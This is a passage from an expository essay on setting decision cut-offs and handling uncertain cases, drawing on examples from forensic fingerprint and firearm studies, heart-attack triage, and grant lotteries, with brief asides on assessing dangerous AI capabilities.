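People who disagree by a factor of 100 about the costs may still agree about most cases. If one person puts the cost ratio at 10 to 1 and another at 1,000 to 1, both would take the cautious action at any score above 37 and the ordinary action at any score below 19. They only need to settle their disagreement for cases with scores between 19 and 37.

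The chest pain study gives a similar result. Investigating everyone except the "no suspicion" group is the best of the four policies at any ratio above about 16 to 1. None of the 441 patients in that group had the condition, but the true rate could be above zero, so this policy might not be best at a very high ratio. If the true rate were 0.8%, about the highest compatible with this result, the policy would remain best up to a ratio of about 120 to 1.

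Vickers and colleagues make this check routine with a method called decision curve analysis. The analyst picks a cut-off, counts the correct and false alarms it would produce, weights the false alarms by the cost ratio that the cut-off implies, and subtracts the result from the number of correct alarms. Repeating this for many cut-offs shows at which ones the test does better than treating everyone or nobody.

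In their data on 740 men, a statistical model for choosing whom to biopsy did better than both alternatives at cut-offs from about 10% to 90%. The researchers thought most men would choose a cut-off between 10% and 40%, so the model seemed useful whatever a particular man's preference. They caution that testing a model on the same data used to build it can make such a result too optimistic.

### When the error size is a guess

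The size of the expert's errors affects the cut-off more than the cost ratio does. If her error size is 20 points instead of 10, the cut-off for a 20-to-1 ratio falls from 33 to 17. With an error size of 10, the ratio would have to rise from 20 to more than 2,000 to lower the cut-off that far. The decision-maker can also easily underestimate the error size without noticing. If he believes it is 10 points and it is really 15, a case scored 33 has a 13% chance of being above the limit, not 4.8%.

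Laboratories can measure their errors by testing samples with known contents. In another of OIML's examples, a laboratory tests farm animals for nandrolone, a steroid that farmers may not use to promote growth but that occurs naturally in some animals. The laboratory adds a known amount of the steroid to ten clean samples and finds that its readings have a standard deviation of 0.20 micrograms per litre. If this figure were exact, the laboratory would need a margin of 0.33 micrograms per litre to be 95% sure that a sample is over the limit. It uses 0.37 because the figure comes from only ten samples.

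Assessors of AI models have no equivalent of a clean sample with a known amount of a substance added, so they would have to guess how much wider to make the margin. Disagreement among experts gives only a lower bound on the error.

If a company can choose its own estimate of the error, it can narrow the margin by claiming to be more precise than it is. Regulators sometimes prevent this by fixing the margin. Anti-doping laboratories, for example, all use the same margin for a given substance, however precise their own equipment is. But a laboratory then gains nothing by measuring more precisely.

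### The price of a wide margin

Even if the costs and the error size are right, a wide margin catches many harmless cases. OIML describes a manufacturer of electrical resistors who uses a margin of only half an error size. Of every 100 resistors, 10 are faulty. Inspection removes 9 of these but also rejects 7 good ones, so almost half of the rejected resistors are good.

In the numerical example, lowering the cut-off from 50 to 33 raises the share of harmless cases treated as dangerous from 8% to 34%. For 100 harmless and 100 dangerous cases, the total penalty still falls from about 168 units to 42, because missed crossings fall from 8 to 0.4. If a missed crossing really is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the extra false alarms are worth accepting.

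But each false alarm may become more costly as false alarms accumulate. Staff who see that most alarms are false may stop taking them seriously, and a company that repeatedly delays harmless products may abandon the rule. If these effects raised the cost of each false alarm from 1 unit to 4, the ratio would be 5 to 1 and the best cut-off would rise to 40.

Reducing the expert's error avoids much of this trade-off. If the error size falls from 10 points to 5 and the ratio stays at 20 to 1, the cut-off rises from 33 to 42. The share of harmless cases treated as dangerous then falls from 34% to 17%, and the share of dangerous cases missed falls from 0.4% to 0.2%.

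## Declining to classify uncertain cases

With the cut-off moved to 33, the decision-maker in the numerical example treats about a third of harmless cases as dangerous. Many of these false alarms come from cases the expert is unsure about, so another approach is to let her decline to classify such cases as above or below the limit.

### When abstaining is worth its cost

In 1970, the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a judge should abstain. The judge compares the expected loss from each of two verdicts with the loss from abstaining, and chooses the option with the smallest loss. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two classes when both kinds of error have the same loss. If an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of *c*, the judge abstains when the probability of either class is between *c* and 1 − *c*.

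In the numerical example, the expected costs are 20 × *p* for the verdict "below" and 1 − *p* for "above", where *p* is again the probability that a case is above the limit. The expert should therefore abstain when:

*c* / 20 < *p* < 1 − *c*

If abstaining has a loss of 0.4, she abstains when the probability is between 2% and 60%, which corresponds to scores from about 29.5 to 52.5. This band extends more than 20 points below the limit of 50 but less than 3 points above it, because a wrong "below" is much worse than a wrong "above".

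The table shows how the band changes with the penalty for abstaining. The last column is based on the assumption that true values are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

| Cost of abstaining | Probabilities in the band | Scores in the band | Cases left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% to 90% | 24 to 63 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 1% to 80% | 27 to 58 | 32% |
| 0.4 | 2% to 60% | 29.5 to 52.5 | 23% |
| 0.8 | 4% to 20% | 32 to 42 | 9% |
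| 0.95 or more | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

The abstention band disappears once abstaining costs about 0.95, because the better verdict never has a higher expected cost than that. At the cost-based cut-off of 4.8%, both verdicts have an expected cost of 0.95, and for any other case the better verdict costs less.

For 100 cases spread evenly from 0 to 100, the cut-off of 33 alone produces about 17 false alarms and 0.2 missed crossings, with a total penalty of 21. If the expert may abstain at a penalty of 0.4 for each case, there are about 3 false alarms, 0.07 missed crossings and 23 abstentions, and the total penalty falls to 13.5. The decision-maker would otherwise have treated about five in six of the abstentions as dangerous. Abstention therefore mostly reduces false alarms here, since the cautious cut-off had already prevented nearly all the missed crossings. The penalty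 of 0.4 has to cover all the consequences of leaving a case undecided, including any harm in the meantime.

The expert can follow Chow's rule by sorting cases into those with probabilities below 2%, above 60% and in between, without stating an exact probability for each.

### The trade between coverage and error

If nobody can say how bad an abstention is, a decision-maker can still look at how much accuracy improves as the expert declines more cases. Machine learning researchers call this selective classification. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes the approach, following a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener. One part of the system makes a prediction and another decides whether to accept it. Researchers measure coverage, the share of cases on which the system gives a verdict, and accuracy on those cases. They can compare systems by plotting accuracy at every level of coverage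 and calculating the area under the curve.

A common baseline is to accept a prediction if the system's confidence in it is high enough. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) also describes systems with a separate component for rejecting cases and others that learn "reject" as an additional answer.

How much abstention helps depends on the mix of cases. The table shows the error rate among decided cases if both kinds of error are equally serious, the cut-off is 50 and the expert declines to classify the cases she scores closest to the cut-off. It compares a population whose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 with one whose true values follow a normal curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 10.

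| Coverage | Errors, evenly spread cases | Errors, cases clustered at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 25% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 22.5% |
| 80% | 2.1% | 20% |
| 60% | 0.3% | 15% |

Declining uncertain cases works best when an expert has a few hard cases among many easy ones. When most cases are clear, declining a fifth of all cases cuts the error rate by about three-quarters. When cases cluster around the limit, the error rate in this example is always a quarter of the share of cases classified, so reducing it to 2% would require declining 92% of cases.

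### Why confidence has to track error

These calculations assume that the expert knows which of her verdicts are likely to be wrong. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the judge knows the exact probabilities, which is impossible in practice.

Overconfidence raises the expected loss most at the lower edge of the band. If the expert's error size is 15 points instead of the 10 she assumes, a case she scores at 29 and calls "below" has about an 8% chance of being above the limit, not 2%. The expected loss from her verdict is then about 1.6 instead of 0.4. At the upper edge, overconfidence matters little, because a score near the limit of 50 means roughly even odds whatever the size of her errors.

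Abstention can reduce accuracy for some cases while improving it overall. Suppose every case has a true value of 60 and the expert declines those she scores between 40 and 60. She scores nine-tenths of the cases without bias, but the rest come from an unfamiliar source and she scores them 15 points too low.

| Cases | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy among decided cases |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 84% | 96% |
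| Unfamiliar | 31% | 18% |
| All | 79% | 90% |

The unfamiliar cases resemble the "wicked" mammograms on which most radiologists were confidently wrong. When the expert classifies these cases correctly, the scores are only slightly above 50, so abstaining removes most of the correct verdicts and leaves many of the confident mistakes. If the bias were only 5 points, abstaining would raise accuracy on these cases too, from 69% to 82%.

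*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that when a machine learning system abstains on uncertain cases, the gaps in its accuracy between groups can widen. Average accuracy generally rises with abstention, so these gaps are easy to miss unless someone checks each group separately. Abstention can still work well if the system was equally accurate for all groups before it began to abstain.

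### Fingerprint examiners

Forensic scientists have long been able to abstain. A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with a print from a known person and reports an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. The examiner can also reject the mark as unusable before seeing the known person's print. Whether two prints come from the same finger is a yes-or-no fact, but the evidence is often incomplete.

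Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners wrongly identified prints from different fingers as a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons, or 0.1%. They wrongly excluded a match for 7.5% of pairs from the same finger. Part of the difference may come from the examiners' professional culture, which treats a false identification as the worse mistake. In terms of Chow's rule, they would then abstain over a wider range of evidence that leans towards a match than of evidence that leans against one.

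Examiners also reached no conclusion in 8,854 of 17,121 responses (52%), according to *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025). This count includes the marks they rejected as unusable.

Examiners differed widely in how often they reached a conclusion, from 15% to 64% of pairs from the same finger and from 7% to 96% of pairs from different fingers. Chance explains some of this variation, because each examiner saw only about 69 same-finger pairs and 33 different-finger pairs. Ulery and colleagues describe one examiner as accurate but ineffective. This examiner made no wrong exclusions, but correctly excluded only 5% of different-finger pairs and identified only 16% of same-finger pairs.

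Examiners who reach few conclusions may be less skilled at using the evidence rather than more careful. Certified examiners reached more conclusions than uncertified ones, with no significant difference in accuracy.

The boundary between "inconclusive" and a firm verdict has borderline cases too. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), by the same team, tested whether examiners would repeat their own decisions and agree with those of others. Most of the inconsistency was about whether there was enough information to reach a conclusion, and it was concentrated on particular pairs of prints.

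### Bullets and cartridge cases

Firearms examiners use a similar scale to judge whether a particular gun fired a bullet or cartridge case. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) reports a study by the FBI and the US government's Ames Laboratory. The researchers sent 173 examiners sets containing one questioned item and two from a known gun. They chose guns and ammunition to make the comparisons difficult.

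In the first round, examiners gave a usable answer for 2,842 sets of bullets that did not match. They correctly eliminated 961, wrongly identified 20 as matches and called the other 1,861 inconclusive. Chumbley and colleagues divide the 20 wrong identifications by all 2,842 answers, which gives a false positive rate of 0.7%, but only about a third of the answers were correct eliminations.

Some of these abstentions had little to do with the marks on the bullets. Examiners said they were reluctant to eliminate a gun they could not test themselves, and some laboratories forbid such eliminations. Chumbley and colleagues suggest that their error rates may be an upper limit for real casework, because their comparisons were unusually hard. But harder comparisons may lead examiners to abstain instead of making mistakes, so the reported error rate might not rise.

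### Three ways to count an inconclusive verdict

The error rate depends heavily on how researchers count inconclusive verdicts. They can leave these verdicts out, count them as errors, or include them in the total but not among the errors, which in effect treats them as correct. The table shows the rate under all three methods, using Luby and Kadane's calculations for fingerprints and Chumbley and colleagues' counts for firearms. It excludes items that examiners judged unusable.

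| Comparison | Counted as correct | Left out | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, different fingers | 0.1% | 0.2% | 21% |
| Fingerprints, same finger | 7.5% | 14% | 55% |
| Bullets, different guns | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66% |
| Bullets, same gun | 2.9% | 3.7% | 23% |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51% |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 1.8% | 2.3% | 26% |

Leaving out inconclusive verdicts changes the error rate by at most a factor of three, but counting them as wrong can raise it a hundredfold. The difference is smaller when examiners rarely abstain. In a handwriting study, for example, 86 examiners wrongly attributed two samples to the same writer in 114 of 3,713 decisions, or 3.1%. Kukucka (2022) calculates in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* that leaving out the inconclusive decisions raises this only to 3.6%.

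Luby and Kadane propose counting only some inconclusive verdicts as errors. Suppose a quarter of all verdicts in a study are inconclusive. If every examiner abstains on the same quarter of the items, the cause is probably the items. If a quarter of the examiners abstain on every item and the rest never abstain, the cause is probably the examiners. Luby and Kadane measure how much the rate of inconclusive verdicts varies between examiners and between items. The share of inconclusive verdicts they attribute to examiners equals the examiners' share of the total variation.

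One analysis attributes about 16% of the inconclusive fingerprint verdicts on non-matching pairs to the examiners. For bullets, the figure is 74%, even among examiners who were willing to rule out a gun from fine marks. Counting these shares as errors would give an error rate of roughly 3% for fingerprints and 43% for bullets. But the method depends on the choice of items. If the bullets in a study are all about equally difficult, more of the inconclusive verdicts appear to be the examiners' fault.

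The firearms figures are doubtful for other reasons, however researchers count inconclusive verdicts. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024), a review by statisticians, concludes that flaws in every study they found leave examiners' error rates unknown. In a later bullet study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (2024), results varied greatly with the gun, the ammunition and the examiner, so Hicklin, Parks and colleagues advised against summarising them with overall rates.

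### Whether "inconclusive" can be a mistake

The dispute over these figures grew after Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, argued that an inconclusive verdict is wrong if the pair of prints contains enough information for an identification or exclusion. They would also count a firm verdict on inconclusive evidence as an error, even if the verdict happened to be true. They proposed that a panel of independent experts or the majority of examiners in a study decide which evidence is inconclusive.

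In their *Commentary on* the article, Weller and Morris (2020) objected to classifying every verdict as either correct or an error, because two prints either match or don't, and an examiner who answers "inconclusive" asserts neither. They also argued that agreement with other examiners measures consistency, not accuracy. In *Continued confusion about inconclusives and error rates* (2020), Dror and Scurich replied that their critics had confused a decision with whether that decision is correct.

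The two sides are partly answering different questions. Dror and Scurich ask whether the examiner used the evidence well, while their critics ask whether the verdict matches the truth. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) separates these questions. It classes an inconclusive verdict as "appropriate" or "inappropriate", rather than correct or incorrect, depending on whether the examiner followed the stated method. The method therefore needs written criteria for when the evidence is sufficient. Without them, an assessor can only rely on other examiners' opinions, and experts can share the same mistake.

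Dror and Scurich are right that abstentions need some kind of assessment. Swofford and colleagues imagine a method that always gives an inconclusive verdict. It has no false positives or false negatives, so its error rates match those of a perfect method, but a court would learn nothing from it.

Treating an inconclusive verdict as no evidence can also be misleading. In the FBI-Ames study, examiners gave inconclusive verdicts on 65% of non-matching bullets but only 20% of matching ones. If the chance of a match was 50% beforehand, an inconclusive verdict would lower it to 24%. With fingerprints, examiners were more likely to abstain when the prints matched, so an inconclusive verdict would raise the chance of a match.

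### How unscored abstentions reward caution

When nobody scores abstentions, an expert can improve her record by avoiding hard cases. Suppose one expert has errors of 10 points and another has errors of 5, and both judge cases clustered around the limit with a spread of 10 points. The less precise expert decides only the clearest fifth of her cases and is wrong on 5% of them. The more precise one decides every case and is wrong on 15%. Going by their published error rates, the first would seem three times as reliable.

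The way abstentions are counted affects an expert's incentive to abstain. If they count as correct, an expert who wants a low error rate should always abstain. Counting them as wrong means she should guess even when she has no idea, since abstaining raises her error rate as much as a wrong answer would. Luby and Kadane also consider counting each abstention as half an error. This removes the reward for avoiding hard cases, but an expert who picks the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time, so she gains nothing by abstaining.

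Leaving abstentions out of the error rate gives an expert an incentive to decline any case she is more likely than average to get wrong. Declining these cases lowers her average, so more of the remaining cases are now worse than average, and she can lower her error rate further by declining them too. Her error rate is lowest if she answers only the case she is most sure of.

Neither the fingerprint study nor the firearms study shows that examiners abstained to protect their records. Both kept results anonymous, which removed much of the personal motive to do so. But the examiners knew they were in a study and may have been more cautious than usual. Swofford and colleagues report that *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) recommends tests that examiners cannot distinguish from ordinary casework. These would show how often examiners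 abstain when they don't know they are being tested.

### Scoring abstentions

The most direct remedy is to penalise each abstention by the loss it causes the decision-maker. If that penalty is 0.4 and the two kinds of error have penalties of 20 and 1, an expert who wants the lowest total penalty should follow Chow's rule. For 100 cases spread evenly from 0 to 100, an expert who always abstains has a total penalty of 40, and one with 10-point errors who follows the rule has 13.5. An expert with 5-point errors who never abstains but uses the best cut-off has about 10, so the ranking now reflects how useful each expert is. Anyone using this remedy has to agree the penalties beforehand, because a different abstention penalty could change the ranking.

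Limiting the share of cases an expert may decline avoids having to decide how bad an abstention is compared with an error. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a method that minimises the cost of errors while keeping abstentions below a set rate. But a fixed limit doesn't adjust to the difficulty of the cases. If an expert may decline 20% of cases, she may have to guess on some in a hard batch, while in an easy batch she can decline cases she could have judged.

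Swofford and colleagues prefer to publish the full table of results, showing how often examiners choose each verdict when the items match and when they don't. They compare two hypothetical methods that both have error rates of 1%. One gives inconclusive verdicts on 10% of matching pairs and 40% of non-matching ones, and the other does the reverse. An inconclusive verdict divides the odds of a match by four under the first method and multiplies them by four under the second, a difference that can't be seen from the error rates alone. The full table also shows when an expert rarely reaches a conclusion, although it doesn't determine how many abstentions are too many.

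### Asking for a probability instead

An expert who must state a probability for every case cannot avoid the hard ones. The decision-maker can then apply Chow's rule to the expert's probabilities to decide which cases to leave unclassified.

A suitable scoring rule also removes the reward for hedging, because an expert minimises her expected penalty by stating the probability she believes. One such rule sets the penalty as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the case is above the limit and 0 if it is below. If she believes there is a 30% chance that a case is above the limit, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she says 30%, 0.25 if she says 50% and 0.30 if she says the case is certainly below.

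This rule is not very sensitive at the low probabilities that matter most in the numerical example. If the expert believes a case has an 8% chance of being above the limit but says 1%, her expected penalty rises by only 0.005. But the decision-maker would then accept the case as below the limit instead of leaving it undecided, which raises the decision-maker's expected loss from 0.4 to 1.6. A decision-maker who relies on such a score would therefore also need to check how often cases with very low stated probabilities turn out to be above the limit.

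A scale with more categories is a compromise between a probability and a plain "inconclusive", but the labels may be misleading. Some fingerprint examiners qualified an inconclusive verdict by noting that the prints had corresponding features, and 81% of these pairs came from the same finger, compared with 59% of all the pairs examined. Firearms examiners have a similar category for bullets with some agreement in their individual marks, but 32% of the bullets they placed in it matched, compared with 33% of all the bullets, so the label gave no useful indication of a match.

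In the handwriting study, examiners could say that the same person "probably" wrote two samples. Kukucka criticised the researchers for counting wrong answers as errors only when the examiner had been definite. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that examiners deliberately use the different levels to express how strong the evidence is. Asking examiners for a probability would largely avoid this argument, because the penalty for a wrong answer would depend on how confident they had been.

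Scoring either verdicts or probabilities requires test cases with known answers. Assessors of dangerous AI capabilities have none, so they can count how often experts abstain but cannot tell whether the experts abstain on the right cases.

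## What to do with a case left undecided

When an expert declines to give a verdict, someone still has to decide what to do. For example, when blood tests neither confirm nor rule out a heart attack, doctors must either admit the patient or send them home. Yildirim, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of patients with suspected NSTE-ACS in the observe zone*, followed 961 such patients at Heidelberg University Hospital. Doctors admitted 52% of them and discharged the rest.

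An undecided case's default is what happens to it in the meantime, and choosing that default is also a decision. In the numerical example, a case with a 30% chance of being above the limit has an expected loss of 6 units if things carry on as usual and 0.7 if the decision-maker takes the cautious action. Chow's rule requires a single penalty for abstaining, but that penalty depends on what happens to the case next.

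### When a further test is worth running

The obvious response to an undecided case is to find out more, but a test costs money, takes time and can be wrong. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets out when a doctor should test, using two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower "testing" threshold, she should neither test nor treat. Above the higher "test-treatment" threshold, she should treat without testing. Between the two, she should test and act on the result.

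Suppose a test in the numerical example detects 80% of crossings, gives a false alarm for 10% of harmless cases and costs 0.1 units. If *p* is again the probability that the case is above the limit, the expected cost of testing first consists of the price of the test, the crossings it misses and its false alarms:

0.1 + 20 × 0.2 × *p* + 1 × 0.1 × (1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 3.9*p*

Taking the ordinary action without a test has an expected loss of 20*p*, which equals the expected loss from testing when *p* = 0.2/16.1, or about 1.2%. Taking the cautious action without a test has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, which equals the expected loss from testing when *p* = 0.8/4.9, or about 16.3%.

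| Chance of being above the limit | Ordinary action at once | Test first | Cautious action at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **0.20** | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 1.00 | **0.40** | 0.95 |
| 10% | 2.00 | **0.59** | 0.90 |
| 20% | 4.00 | 0.98 | **0.80** |

*The lowest expected cost in each row is in bold.*

*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that when a test is available, a single cut-off splits into two. Here, the cut-off of 4.8% becomes a range from 1.2% to 16.3%, or expert scores from about 28 to 40. If true values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 13 of every 100 cases fall within this range. Testing these cases lowers the total penalty for 100 cases from 21 to about 17.

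A test is useful only if its result could change the action. A book from the National Academies Press describes an exercise test that would leave the probability of disease at 98% if the result was abnormal and 76% if it was normal. The result wouldn't change the decision of a doctor who would treat the patient at either probability. In the numerical example, even a free test would be worth running only at probabilities between 0.6% and 18.4%, because outside that range neither result would move the probability across the 4.8% threshold. If the test cost more than about 0.67 units, it wouldn't be worth running on any case.

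The calculation assumes that the test detects 80% of the above-limit cases that the decision-maker sends for testing. But an above-limit case that an expert scored low is probably only just above the limit, and the test may detect a smaller share of these cases. If it detected only 50%, the range would shrink to 2.0–7.3%.

Other assumptions make the range too narrow. Many tests give a graded reading, and Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that treating such a test as a yes or no leads doctors to test too little. A doctor can require a strongly abnormal reading before she treats an improbable disease, and a strongly normal one before she dismisses a probable disease. Suppose the readings in the example follow normal curves of equal width, and the 80% detection rate and 10% false alarm rate describe one possible cut-off. If the decision-maker chooses the best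 cut-off for each case, testing is worthwhile from about 1.1% to 53%.

Repeating a test can also help with cases that one test cannot settle. If a case starts at 30%, one clear result from the 80% test lowers the probability to 8.7%, which is still above the cut-off of 4.8%. A second clear result lowers it to 2.1%. A decision-maker willing to run the test twice, stopping if the first result is positive, should start testing at any probability up to about 40%. These figures assume that the two tests err independently, and a second clear result adds little if both tend to make the same errors.

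### Three groups for suspected heart attacks

Emergency departments in many countries sort patients with suspected heart attacks into three groups, much as Pauker and Kassirer recommend. Doctors measure troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, when the patient arrives and usually again an hour later. A low and stable level rules out a heart attack, and a high or quickly changing level "rules in" one, which means doctors treat it as likely. Everyone else goes into an "observe" group.

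Völschow, Strauß and colleagues (2026) checked this procedure with a new troponin test on 1,415 patients in Hamburg, in *Diagnostic validation of a novel high-sensitivity cardiac troponin T assay*. They left out patients with the type of heart attack that shows most clearly on a heart tracing. A heart attack was ruled out if the first reading was below 8 nanograms per litre and the pain had begun more than three hours earlier, or if the first reading was below 18 and changed by less than 2 within an hour. It was ruled in if the first reading was at least 112 or the change was at least 10. The table gives results calculated from the researchers' counts.

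| Group | Patients | Share of all patients | Had a heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | 769 | 54% | 4 (0.5%) |
| Observed | 412 | 29% | 30 (7%) |
| Ruled in | 234 | 17% | 137 (59%) |

These percentages happen to fit the thresholds in the numerical example, with 0.5% below the testing range, 7% inside it and 59% above it. A doctor who assumed that half the observed patients were having a heart attack would greatly overestimate their risk, while one who sent them all home would miss 30 heart attacks. Völschow and colleagues applied the rules to stored blood samples, so their study measures how well the rules sort patients but not how patients fare when doctors follow them.

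The Heidelberg patients described at the start of this section were also in the observe group, and doctors still had to decide whether to admit or discharge them. After further investigation, 7.2% turned out to have had a heart attack, and 5.1% died within a year. Based on Yildirim and colleagues' figures, about 2.4% of the discharged patients died within a year, compared with 7.7% of those admitted. The doctors evidently used other information to identify many of the lower-risk patients. These figures don't show whether admission helped anyone, because the admitted patients were probably sicker to begin with.

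Longer follow-up also suggests that it is a mistake to treat "undecided" as "probably fine". *High-sensitivity cardiac troponin and the early rule out of myocardial infarction* describes a pooled analysis in which 8.1% of observed patients died or had a serious heart problem within a year, compared with 10% of those ruled in. Some observed patients may have had heart disease without having a heart attack that day, and a test that settles whether they had a heart attack can leave that danger unresolved.

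The observe group ranges from 22% to 37% of patients across the cohorts in that analysis, and *Comprehensive validation of early diagnostic algorithms for myocardial infarction* reports 40% among 407 patients. A better rule can make this group smaller. In *Machine learning for diagnosing non-ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction*, a statistical model left 439 of 1,915 patients under observation, compared with 521 under the standard procedure. The model ruled out 60 more patients without a noticeable loss of safety and ruled in 22 more, but the reported percentages imply that the larger rule-in group contained no more heart attacks.

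Yildirim and colleagues tried to sort the observed patients further. They combined a risk score, based on factors such as age, heart rate and blood pressure, with several other blood tests. Among 332 patients with a low score and at most one abnormal result, nobody died within 30 days and three died within a year. The researchers suggest that such patients could have their remaining tests outside hospital. They chose the combination using the same patients but confirmed the findings in a separate group from Hamburg.

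### Burdens of proof

If no further test is available or worth doing, a burden of proof can settle undecided cases by fixing in advance which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A criminal court acquits a defendant unless the prosecution proves guilt, whereas a drug regulator normally keeps a new medicine off the market until the manufacturer has shown that it is safe and effective.

As when setting a cut-off, which side to favour depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* observes that doctors may treat a patient for malaria even if the disease is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. But they want to be almost certain that a suspicious lump in the lung is cancer before giving chemotherapy, because the treatment is so toxic.

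Putting the burden of proof on the wrong side can greatly increase the total penalty. In the numerical example, the 4.8% cut-off puts the burden on showing that a case is harmless, and the total penalty for 100 evenly spread cases is 21. If the decision-maker instead treats every case as below the limit unless she is at least 95.2% sure that it is above, she misses 17 of the 50 crossings and the total penalty rises to 338. The second rule would be right if a false alarm were 20 times as bad as a missed crossing, which is closer to how criminal courts weigh errors.

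The burden of proof also affects how much evidence the decision-maker will have. If undecided cases count as harmless, a manufacturer may gain by not running a test that could reveal a danger. If they count as dangerous, the manufacturer has a reason to test its product, but also to choose tests that the product is likely to pass. The decision-maker can limit this by choosing the tests herself or requiring the manufacturer to report every test it runs.

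Whoever sets the burden of proof should check that someone could meet it. For a case that starts at 30%, the single clear test result described earlier could never show that it is below the limit. A rule that allowed only that test would in effect be a permanent ban, while appearing to leave the question open. A ban may be the right decision, but those responsible should make it openly.

### Drawing lots for research grants

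Some research funders leave undecided cases to chance. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), the country's main public research funder, draws lots among proposals near the funding line, the point in the ranking at which the money runs out. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, set out a method for choosing these proposals:

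1. Panel members score every proposal, and a statistical model estimates its quality, allowing for the fact that some members are stricter than others.
2. The model calculates each proposal's expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each rival is better. A proposal with two rivals that have a 30% and a 60% chance of being better has an expected rank of 1.9.
3. The funder draws a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford.
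4. Each proposal also has a range that has a 50% chance of containing its true rank. The funder accepts proposals whose whole range is better than the line, rejects those whose whole range is worse, and draws lots among the rest.

A range with more than a 50% chance of containing the true rank would be wider and would send more proposals to the lottery. Heyard and colleagues describe 50% as a political choice, made to keep the lottery groups small because drawing lots is controversial. When they applied the method to 79 fellowship proposals that five panels had discussed in 2020, only two panels needed a draw, each with four proposals competing for two places.

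The SNSF's first draw for ordinary research projects, in March 2021, affected 9 of 278 proposals. According to the SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*, staff put each proposal's number into an opaque capsule, draw the capsules from a clear bowl and film the process. The foundation argues that a draw is fairer than further discussion because it is blind, while unconscious bias may influence panel members who try to separate equally good proposals. A draw also saves time.

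Uncertainty about quality doesn't by itself justify a lottery. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that if a funder knows the relevant probabilities, some fixed choice has at least as high an expected value as any lottery. A lottery's expected value is an average of the expected values of the choices it might produce, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.

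They defend lotteries for situations in which the funder can't put probabilities on which proposals are better. Suppose two proposals compete for one grant and nobody can tell which is better. If the funder picks one, its chance of picking the better one might be zero. A coin toss guarantees a 50% chance, whichever proposal is better. The argument depends on caring about the worst possible case, but it explains why someone might prefer a lottery to an arbitrary choice.

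The line between proposals that enter a lottery and those that don't can also be arbitrary. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) tested existing lottery designs on real reviews, including some from the SNSF. Changing one reviewer's score by one point could change an applicant's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points. They propose making the chance rise steadily with the score, so that small differences in scores don't have large effects. For example, four proposals competing for two places might have chances of 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%.

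### Why lots do not suit severe hazards

A funder with money for 100 grants has to reject some proposals, and if two are about equally good, it matters little which one it funds. A safety authority usually has no such quota, so it can take the cautious action for every undecided case. Its two possible mistakes may also differ greatly in how much harm they do. In the numerical example, if a case has a 20% chance of being above the limit, the expected loss is 0.8 for the cautious action, 4 for the ordinary action, and 2.4 for a coin toss between them.

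The worst-case argument for deciding by lottery is weak. Suppose the authority has no idea how likely a case is to be above the limit. If it always takes the cautious action, the worst outcome is a false alarm, which counts as a loss of 1. If it draws lots so that 20 of every 21 cases get the cautious action, the expected loss is about 0.95 whether the case is dangerous or harmless. No lottery has a lower worst-case expected loss. The improvement over always being cautious is only about 5%, and the lottery would let through 1 in 21 dangerous cases at random.

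A lottery is also fairer for awarding grants than for deciding whether a ferry may sail. Grant applicants all want the benefit, have an equal chance of getting it, and know about the draw when they apply. The people at risk from an unseaworthy ferry are not competing with its owner, and they gain nothing from knowing that the decision to let it sail was unbiased.

Drawing lots can still help a safety authority choose which cases to inspect, since inspections are often scarce. For example, it could test a random sample of the cases its experts call "very unlikely" to be dangerous, even though none would be worth testing on its own. The results would show whether the experts' low probabilities are accurate, and nobody could predict which cases the authority would inspect.

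### Provisional measures

A decision-maker can also take a provisional measure, which applies only until better evidence arrives. Doctors who suspect tuberculous meningitis, a dangerous infection around the brain, sometimes start treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* explains that the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile is lower for severely ill patients and can change as a patient improves or deteriorates, so doctors may need to review their decision within days. Anthropic took a provisional measure in 2025 when it applied stronger safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 before establishing whether the model needed them.

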